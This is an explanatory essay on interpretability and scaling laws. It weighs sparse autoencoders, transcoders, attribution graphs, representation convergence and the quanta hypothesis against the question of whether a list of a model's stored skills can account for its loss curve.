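"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes an autoencoder with 16 million entries, trained on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from a late layer of GPT-4. About 7% of its entries were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating. An earlier autoencoder by Templeton and colleagues had 34 million entries, of which only 12 million were alive. Researchers choose the number of entries before training, so 16 million is not a count of the features in GPT-4.

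The labels people give the entries are less reliable than they look. One feature, for example, activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated method gave the explanation "the word stop" a high score because it mostly checked whether the explanation covered the cases where the feature was active. It gave much less weight to the other uses of "stop", where the feature was inactive. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and their entries become more specific.

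### Putting the reconstruction back

A more objective test is to replace the model's activations with the reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure the loss. If the dictionary contained everything that mattered, the loss would stay the same.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. By a more common measure, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. That measure compares the reconstruction with setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing them ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If a model's normal loss were 2 nats and zeroing raised it to 12, recovering 98.2% would still leave the loss 0.18 nats above normal.

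The compute figure is much more informative for a theory of scaling. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), as *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a reducible loss about 47% higher. Replacing the activations at just one layer causes this increase.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports newer measurements for nine open models, including GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Replacing the models' activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats per prediction. For comparison, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss difference of about 0.06 nats between Chinchilla and Gopher.

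The largest increase was in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters:

| Model | Normal loss (nats) | Loss with reconstruction (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.20 |

With the reconstruction in place, the larger model predicts about as badly as the unmodified smaller one, so losing what this dictionary misses worsens prediction about as much as a fivefold reduction in parameters. Better autoencoders would presumably miss less. When the direction in which the activations vary most was handled separately, the added prediction error fell by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 11% in each of the other eight models.

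Some of the damage is also easy to repair. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) added a short final stage of training that directly rewards matching the model's predictions, and reduced the gap in loss by 20–50%. However, on tests of the features themselves, some scores went up and others went down. A dictionary can evidently get better at preserving predictions without getting better at identifying features. In the extreme case, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly by having a separate entry for every possible one, and we would learn nothing from it.

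Larger dictionaries alone may not close the gap. Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error falls as a power law in the number of entries, but levels off above zero. Their fitted formula implies that, with 32 active features, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about a fifth of the variance in GPT-4's activations unexplained. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. Extrapolating to an infinite dictionary is risky, but the trend with model size is also discouraging, since larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

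### Tracing individual predictions

Researchers use transcoders to study how a model computes one feature from others, which a list of features doesn't show. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. A transcoder can therefore substitute for the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder only describes activations at one point. Google DeepMind (2025) publicly released a large collection of both for its Gemma models.

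The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains that transcoders help because, if we hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder features is linear. If an early feature has a strength of 3, and each unit of it adds 0.4 to the input of a later feature, its direct contribution is 1.2, and we can draw an arrow of that weight from the first feature to the second. An attribution graph is a diagram of many such arrows, leading from the words of a prompt to the model's next token.

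*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it uses the intermediate step. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to compute its last digit. The second path is addition modulo 10, which is related to the task the small networks learned.

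They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these explanations cover a small part of what the model does. Each graph applies to only one prompt, and whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct appears in it as an unexplained error term. The graphs also hold attention fixed. For an induction head, the graph could show that the model copied "Lovelace" from an earlier position, but not why the head attended to that position, which is the most interesting step.

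### Dividing up the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders both describe activations. Parameter decomposition tries to divide up the weights instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write a network's parameters as a sum of components:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

The method splits a network's parameters into components and trains them to meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original parameters, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple. If the method works, each component is a mechanism the network uses, and we can remove it and see which inputs the network no longer handles correctly.

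This helps with the loss test because all the components together reproduce the network, leaving no residue. The remaining question is how few components are enough for each input. But the method takes a lot of compute, and the first tests were on toy networks for which the researchers already knew the right answer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, introduces a method that needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings, but demonstrates this only on slightly larger toy networks.

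### Words the model could say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried a more selective approach. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks only for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 texts:

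J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and h_final is the list at the last one. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. High-scoring tokens are those that these activations tend to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over texts separates this general tendency from what happens in one particular context.

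In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the copying, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word was in the output. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

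These directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and only about 25 concepts are active at once. Yet they seem to matter a great deal for what the model reports. The researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into a part made of these directions, which held about 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder, which held about 93%. In the swap experiments, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the small part, and in 5% when they swapped the remainder.

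This shows that explained variance can be a misleading measure of a dictionary's quality, since a small part of the activations can have a large effect. But with these directions suppressed, the model could still write fluently, although it struggled with harder reasoning. Most of its skill at predicting ordinary text, and so most of the reduction in its loss, probably comes from the other 90% of the variance. The lens also finds only concepts that fit into one token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable.

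### Is a dictionary entry a part of the model?

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) collect the weaknesses of these methods in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They treat the loss added by reconstructions as a serious problem, but some of their other objections would remain even if reconstructions added no loss.

The most basic problem is that without an agreed definition of a feature, nobody can say whether a dictionary is correct. The entries also change with the dictionary's size. A small dictionary might have one entry for punctuation, while a larger one has separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks. If larger dictionaries kept dividing the same things more finely, there would be no natural number of features.

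Training an autoencoder to use few active features can also distort its dictionary entries, a problem researchers call feature absorption. Suppose a model represents both "starts with S" and "snake". Describing the word "snake" with both takes two active features. The autoencoder can use just one by including the first letter in its "snake" entry and leaving "starts with S" inactive for that word. The "starts with S" entry then has an exception that comes from the autoencoder's objective and may have nothing to do with the model.

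Another difficulty is that some features may be curved. The modular-addition network represents numbers as points on a circle, and it can add because neighbouring numbers are neighbours on the circle. A sparse autoencoder describes activations as sums of separate directions, so it could represent the circle with one dictionary entry for each number or short arc. The reconstruction might be very accurate, but someone reading the dictionary would not see that the entries form a circle, and so would miss the algorithm.

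People can still use a dictionary entry to change a model's behaviour or to form a hypothesis and test it, but these objections are a good reason not to assume that each of the 16 million entries is a separate part of the model.

### Do different models contain the same things?

If different models learned the same features, that would be some evidence that the features aren't artefacts of one training run or one method. Individual features are hard to compare without a definition of a feature, so researchers mostly compare how models arrange whole inputs.

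*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Its main measure compares nearest neighbours in a collection of captioned pictures. For each picture, one list contains the ten other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, and a second contains the ten other captions that a language model represents as most similar to that picture's caption. If three pictures in the first list have their captions in the second, the score is 0.3. The overall score is the average over the collection.

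Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models. Huh and colleagues plausibly suggest that training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ, because fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the trend depends on how similarity is measured. Some similarity scores rise with a model's width even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs of layers, which raises their best match by chance. To correct for both effects, the team repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated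 the score each time. If the real score is 0.5 and the shuffled scores rarely exceed 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

They then checked how closely each measure correlated with the language model's ability. After the correction, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, which compares the pattern of similarities between all the inputs, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

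Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even shared nearest neighbours are good evidence that image and text models agree. The original test used only 1,024 image-text pairs, so a picture of a car might have few other cars in the collection, and both models would choose those because nothing else was close. With 15 million pairs to choose from, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement held up only when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. Models trained on the same kind of data still agreed with each other in the larger collections, so the test hadn't simply become too hard. Image and text models seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

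Later papers have narrowed the disagreement but not settled it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the convergence extends beyond close neighbours. The team connected all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links and checked which links two models shared. This agreement also grew with the models' capacity, but it weakened when the links had to have similar lengths. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off for recent language models, whereas *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. Even then, image and text models agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do.

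Architecture may explain some of the similarity between language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. By this measure, training made the models less alike. The exact values may not mean much, because CKA is sensitive to a model's size. But since untrained models can also score high, a high score alone isn't evidence that two models learned the same thing.

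None of these measures compares circuits. Two networks could place every input next to the same neighbours and still compute their answers differently. In the modular-addition experiments, networks learned different circuits even though each question had only one right answer. Researchers can't yet assume that the parts found in one model also exist in another, even if the two models have equal losses.

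## Can what a model stores be added up to give its loss curve?

If interpretability researchers listed every fact, rule and circuit in a language model, the list alone wouldn't give the loss curve. We would also have to know how many parameters each item takes up, how much data a model needs to learn it, the order in which models learn the items, and how much each one lowers the loss.

If knowing an item cuts the loss from 5 nats to 1 on one token in every 1,000, it lowers the average loss by 0.004 nats. With such figures for every item, we could calculate the loss curve by working out which items a model lacks at each model size and amount of data, then adding up how much each missing item raises the loss. Nobody has these figures for any language model, but in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out what figures could make the total follow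 a power law.

### The quanta hypothesis

They suppose that predicting text takes a long list of quanta (separate facts or skills, each either learned or not), and that models learn the most useful ones first, so a large model has everything a small one has plus some rarer quanta. The share of tokens that depend on the kth quantum falls as a power of k:

p_k = k^−(1+a) / ζ(1+a)

The constant ζ(1+a) just makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token depends on exactly one quantum, and lacking it adds Δ nats to the loss on that token. A model with the first n quanta then has a reducible loss of

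L − E = Δ Σ p_k (over all k > n) ≈ Δ n^−a / (a ζ(1+a))

This is the same kind of sum as in the spectral theories, with skills in place of a kernel's components. If a = 0.34, the first 1,000 quanta cover all but about 8% of tokens, and the first million cover all but 0.8%. The millionth quantum matters for about one token in 390 million.

If every quantum takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for N/c quanta. Its reducible loss then falls as N^−a, so α_N = a.

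For data, suppose a model learns a quantum once the training text contains R examples of it. D tokens contain about D·p_k examples of the kth quantum, so the rarest one the model learns is the one for which D·p_n = R. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(1+a), the number of quanta learned grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and

α_D = a/(1+a)

The data exponent is smaller because extra text mostly repeats quanta the model already has, while extra parameters can all go to new ones.

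This formula links two exponents that people usually fit separately, so measurements can contradict it. With Chinchilla's published α_N of 0.34, it gives an α_D of 0.25, not far below the published 0.28. But the formula, a/(1+a), always makes α_D smaller than α_N, and the replication's α_D of 0.37 is larger than its α_N. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on web text and got an α_N of 0.35 and an α_D of 0.51 with one set of training choices, which is a worse mismatch. Another set gave 0.50 and 0.41, where α_D is at least the smaller of the two. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from older studies and found them too messy to decide the question. No single pair of exponents is decisive, but the replication's values count against the simplest version.

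That version also treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks. If a model has room for a million quanta but its training text has enough examples of only 100,000, it learns only those 100,000, and making it larger doesn't help. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) smooths this limit into a joint formula for parameters and data. Unlike in Chinchilla's formula, the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available.

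### A task made of separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input had 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit was on, and it identified the subtask. For each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular task bits was odd or even, but it was not given their positions. The frequency of subtask k was proportional to k^−1.4, so a = 0.4.

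In networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, the average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. On each subtask, however, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly, usually earlier for the more common subtasks. A smooth loss curve can therefore be the average of hundreds of sudden drops.

The exponents matched less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Part of the gap arises because learning time grew as p^−0.81 instead of p^−1, so rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. That would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The rest may come partly from the list ending at subtask 500, because the loss has to reach zero when the subtasks run out, which steepens the curve. The exponent in parameters was also somewhat too low when a was small and too high when a was large.

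*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) explains why the drops are sudden. In the paper's model, a product of two adjustable numbers represents how well each skill has been learned. This product grows along the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a deep linear network. A skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency. With a = 0.6, the second skill takes about 3 times as long to learn as the first, and the fifth about 13 times.

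They set one constant by watching an ordinary two-layer network learn a single skill. With that constant, the model predicted fairly well when a network trained on five skills would learn each one as training time increased. Extended versions did the same for increasing data and width. The model also gives a compute exponent of a/(2+a), or 0.145 if a = 0.34. But its skills are built in from the start, so it only has to adjust their strengths, and no input needs more than one skill.

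*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case without that last restriction. A network learns to imitate a target network whose neurons can all contribute to the answer for the same input. It learns each target neuron abruptly, at a different time. If the neurons' contributions follow a power law, the total loss still falls smoothly as a power law.

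The mechanism works mathematically, and ordinary networks learn this way when the data consist of separate skills with the right frequencies. These results don't establish whether text is like that.

### Looking for quanta in a language model

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as it should if a single quantum is responsible. For most tokens, it fell at several sizes, which they interpret as several quanta helping to predict the same token. They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, borrowing the terms from genetics. Allowing for polygenic tokens reconciles the hypothesis with these results, but makes it harder to test, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve.

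They then tried to find the quanta. If two tokens depend on the same quantum, their losses should have similar gradients with respect to the model's parameters. So they used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embedding tables, to compute the gradient for each of 10,000 tokens, and grouped tokens with similar gradients into 400 clusters.

Many clusters made sense. One contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence, even though the numbers differed. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, which the model had usually predicted for a consistent reason. In a model trained on children's stories, one cluster contained only "time" after "Once upon a", and another seemed to involve choosing a noun that the story had already mentioned.

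If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should fall as a power of their rank. Michaud and colleagues had measured an α_N of 0.083 for the Pythia models, so they expected a slope of −1.08. They found a slope of about −1.24, which they count as rough agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

The comparison is very rough. The 0.083 describes the total loss, like Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076, whereas the theory concerns the reducible loss. If the right exponent is closer to Chinchilla's 0.34, the expected slope is −1.34, and −1.24 agrees with that just as well, so the measurement can't distinguish two exponents that differ by a factor of four. When the researchers applied the method to the artificial task, where they knew the slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

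The choice of tokens is a bigger problem. The researchers used only tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, which is reasonable because they could only find mechanisms the model had learned. But such tokens contribute almost nothing to the average loss, most of which comes from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. The researchers also left out tokens that the model could predict by repeating earlier text, partly because the method had trouble grouping them. This excluded the skill that induction heads provide, which is probably the clearest example of a discrete skill in language models.

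The clusters are therefore good evidence that gradients contain information about what a model is doing. They don't show how the model does it, how many parameters it uses to do it, or how much each skill reduces the loss.

### Are skills discrete, independent and in one place?

Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation of gradual improvement. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes an intermediate model, in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel instead of one at a time. The original quanta model is a limiting case of this one. In another regime, the loss depends on how well the network can approximate the data distribution, as in geometric theories.

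*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that the quanta they find often aren't interpretable skills, and that the hypothesis usually treats skills as independent contributions that add up. The last objection matters most for adding up what a model stores, because one item can change the value of another.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, study a task where we can calculate exactly how much each skill lowers the loss. The answer depends on two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and is 0 only if both bits are 1. A network that computes neither bit can only learn that the answer is 1 three times out of four, which leaves a loss of 0.81 bits. Computing one bit settles the answer half the time and lowers the loss to 0.5 bits, and computing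 both lowers it to zero. Whichever bit the network learns to compute first therefore removes 0.31 bits of loss and the other removes 0.5, so neither skill makes a fixed contribution. In their experiment, the loss on such a task paused near 0.5 bits before falling to zero.

Minniti and colleagues also replace frequency with a more plausible rule for the order of learning. A network should tend to learn next the quantum with the largest ratio of demand (how often examples need it) to conditional complexity (how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned). For example, computing x⁸ may be much easier to learn if the network first learns squaring, which it can then apply three times.

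The order in which networks learn quanta depends on the training data in a complicated way. One experiment used simple "parent" tasks and "child" tasks that could build on them. Networks learned the parents first when the child tasks came up 1.1 times as often, but when the child tasks came up five times as often, they learned most of the children first, apparently by a more direct route. The tasks were the same, but the networks seem to have divided them into different parts. A list of quanta may therefore be specific to a training run, so we can't assume that the text alone determines it.

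Skills may not have a definite place in the network either. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) finds that a model's skills often aren't confined to a set of components that researchers could keep while pruning the rest. It also finds that networks sometimes need training on a broad range of tasks to learn a narrow one, because the narrow skill builds on others. If skills share parameters, there is no obvious way to decide how many to attribute to each skill. Two skills that use 1,000 parameters each and share 600 of them use 1,400 together, and we could divide the shared 600 between them however we liked.

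### Partial bridges

Induction heads come closest to a complete entry in the inventory, because their formation produces a visible bump in the training curve. One-layer transformers, which can't normally form these heads, don't have the bump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models also suddenly improved at using earlier text.

Even for induction heads, it's hard to say how many nats they take off the loss. Removing them from a trained model raises the loss, but it also disrupts later layers that depend on their output. Training a model that can't form them gives a different estimate, because the model may learn a partial substitute. Induction heads are also unusually easy to notice because so much text repeats itself. A skill that matters for one token in a million could form just as suddenly without visibly changing the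 average loss.

Researchers can look for smaller jumps by measuring the loss separately on groups of similar examples. They can also train one dictionary of features on several checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) and see when each feature appears. This shows the order in which the model learns features, but a feature that becomes stronger doesn't necessarily lower the loss.

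Minniti and colleagues tried to connect what a model stores to its loss curve, using a small transformer that turns numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They used its gradients at many checkpoints to work out which examples improved together and when, which gave 13 candidate quanta. They then built a simpler model around these candidates. It had 35.7% of the original's parameters, and its top prediction matched the original's 84.7% of the time.

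The average learning curve of the 13 candidates had a correlation of 0.991 with the transformer's improvement on new examples. The candidates' sum ought to resemble the loss curve anyway, because Minniti and colleagues found them by measuring how much each update should reduce the loss. The division into parts is more interesting, because many of the simpler model's components responded to recognisable properties such as a particular output word. Minniti and colleagues haven't tested the method on ordinary text, and they don't yet know whether the same parts would appear in another training run.

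The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on a large sample of inputs. The calculation starts by treating the quantities inside the network as independent, then corrects the estimate wherever the weights indicate dependence.

For example, let x be a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Each has an average output of 0.40. Treating them as independent gives an estimate of 0.16 for the average of their product, but the true average is 0 because they are never active together. Accounting for the fact that both outputs depend on the same x, with opposite signs, corrects the estimate.

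This approach treats each part of the inventory as a reason to correct the estimate, and measures the part's importance by the size of the correction. That is close to what we need to add the parts up into a loss curve, and it doesn't require skills to be discrete. But calculating a language model's average loss this way would also require a mathematical description of its inputs, which exists for a bell curve but not for English.

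### Different inventories, same curve

Even a perfect loss curve wouldn't determine which inventory produced it. Suppose each prediction needs one item, and the kth most common item has a frequency of 1/(k(k+1)), giving 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. One model of width m stores the m most common items perfectly and lacks the rest. It loses 1 unit whenever a prediction needs a missing item, and the missing items' frequencies add up to 1/(m+1), so that is its average loss. Another model of width m stores every item, but the items overlap, as in superposition, and interference adds a loss of 1/m to each prediction. Both losses fall roughly as 1/m when m is large.

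| | Rare items missing | All items stored with interference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of the 100 most common items, width 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Loss on any other item, width 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average loss, width 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| Average loss, width 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The curves are almost identical, but increasing the width adds 900 new items in one model and makes every existing item more accurate in the other. We could tell the models apart by looking at the loss on individual items, if we knew what the items were. Most of Pythia's tokens improved at several model sizes, which looks somewhat more like the model with interference, but the same pattern would appear if each token depended on many discrete quanta.

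The exponents don't settle it even if we accept the quanta hypothesis. Minniti and colleagues allow rarer quanta to cost more, so that the kth takes up k^u parameters and needs k^v examples. The exponents become

α_N = a/(1+u) and α_D = a/(1+a+v)

This removes the conflict with the Chinchilla replication. We can get an α_N of 0.35 and an α_D of 0.37 with a = 0.6, u = 0.71 and v = 0.02, but also with a = 1, u = 1.86 and v = 0.70. Two measured exponents can't determine three unknowns, so someone would have to measure the frequencies or the costs separately, which means finding at least some of the quanta.

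The tools for finding what a model stores aren't accurate enough yet. Replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction typically adds more to the loss than doubling Chinchilla's training data should remove, so the loss from what the autoencoder misses is larger than the improvement we would want it to explain.

To improve further, a model must learn ever rarer quanta. With a = 0.34, a model that has learned a million quanta needs about 7.7 million in total to halve its reducible loss. The most common of the additional quanta occurs about once in 390 million tokens, and the rarest about once in 6 billion. The 40 billion tokens used to train Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary would have contained the millionth quantum about 100 times and the 7.7-millionth about seven times. The 10,000 tokens in the clustering experiment would almost certainly contain neither. Researchers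 can most easily find the quanta that every reasonably large model already has, and once learned, those hardly affect the slope of the loss curve.

### Does a theory of the curve need a list?

A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature, its volume and the number of molecules, without knowing where each molecule is. Perhaps a theory can similarly explain the loss curve without accounting for what the model stores.

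*Neural Scaling Universality* holds that generic mechanisms fix the exponents and the data affect only the coefficients. If so, someone could derive the shape of the curve without identifying a single circuit. But the coefficients matter a great deal in practice. In this theory, the best number of tokens per parameter is the cube of the ratio between the data coefficient and the parameter coefficient, so a 10% error in that ratio changes the optimum by about a third. Nobody has derived the coefficients, and they may well depend on what there is to learn in the text.

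The quanta hypothesis doesn't strictly need a list of quanta either. The exponents depend on how the frequencies of quanta and the resources each one requires are distributed, not on what any particular quantum does. The hypothesis is more like the kinetic theory of gases, which uses the distribution of molecular speeds. Physicists could derive that distribution, but Michaud and colleagues had to assume theirs and then look for quanta to check it.

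To know what a model can do, we need a list of what it stores. We can't work out its skills from the loss curve, just as we can't work out from the gas law that oxygen is safe to breathe and carbon monoxide isn't, because both gases obey nearly the same law. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if we could estimate how often a skill would help in the training text, we could forecast when models will acquire it. If a skill matters for one token in 100 million and takes 1,000 examples to learn, a model should acquire it after about 100 billion tokens. To make that forecast, we would have to identify the skill, count how often it is useful in the text, and measure how many examples it takes to learn, and we can't get any of this from the loss curve.
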